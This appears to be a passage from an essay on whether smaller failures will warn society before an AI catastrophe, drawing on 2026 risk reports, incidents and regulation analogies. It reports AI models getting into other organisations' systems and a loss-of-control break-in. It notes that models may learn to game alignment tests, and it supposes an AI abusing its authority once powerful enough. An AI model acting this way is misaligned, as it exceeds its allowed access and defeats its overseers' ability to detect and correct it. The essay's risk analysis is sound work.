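AI capabilities may not stay limited enough to be reassuring for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

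A record can also look clean because nobody has found the failures. The same commentary mentions an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters against misuse, that the company had not noticed earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, and found three. A fourth came to light in August, after Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR and discovered that the first search had missed some. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

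### Small failures before large ones

Society can still learn by trial and error if catastrophes share their causes with smaller failures. Suppose a type of fault causes 50 small accidents for every catastrophe. The chance that a small accident comes first is 98 percent (50/51). Even if outsiders notice only one small accident in five, they have a 91 percent chance of a warning before the catastrophe (10/11). But if half of all catastrophes come from faults that never cause small accidents, at least half will come without such a warning.

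The past year partly supports this reply. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call the Hugging Face break-in the most prominent of several recent loss-of-control incidents, and the companies involved responded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. By the end of September, METR's president had testified about the incidents at a Senate hearing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

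A warning is useful only if people have time to fix its cause. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. She also points out that when a model does well on alignment tests, its training may have taught it to game them. A company could therefore train away the visible misbehaviour, and with it the warning, without removing the underlying danger. Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller failures at all, for instance if an AI system abuses its authority only once it has enough of it to succeed.

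Reckless firms might also go bankrupt before they cause a catastrophe. Suppose a careless firm has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing one, or about 2 percent over 20 years. If it also has a 5 percent yearly chance of ruin from a smaller failure, the 20-year chance of catastrophe falls to about 1.3 percent. But if its yearly chance of ruin is 0.13 percent, the top of the rough range for automated trading firms, the chance of catastrophe barely changes.

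Selection among firms protects society when small failures are frequent and put the firms responsible out of business, and when no one else buys and keeps using their software. The firms that are careless about small failures must also be the ones that are careless about catastrophes. But a company could easily be strict about everyday errors, which lose it customers, and lax about a disaster that would ruin its competitors too.

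### Rules that bind every competitor

A disaster can also protect society by changing the law. When the Titanic sank in 1912, it had lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, which was still more than British rules required. In 1914 governments agreed on a convention that required places for everyone. Under such a rule, a careful shipping line needn't worry that rivals will undercut it by carrying fewer boats. South Korea's financial regulator similarly drew up safety measures for the whole derivatives market in the year after HanMag's accident.

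This reply is strong when society survives a disaster with its government intact and investigators can find the cause. Bostrom thinks a major but survivable catastrophe might eventually make people take existential risk seriously, though he calls it the worst possible way to learn. He also warns that some dangers would require every state to cooperate, because one state's refusal could undo the benefits.

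Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments to caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. That argument gives even a cautious developer a reason not to fall behind.

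Binding rules could remove some of that pressure. But if people were losing control gradually, governments would have to pass the rules without a disaster to prompt them, and while delegation was still raising profits and tax revenue.
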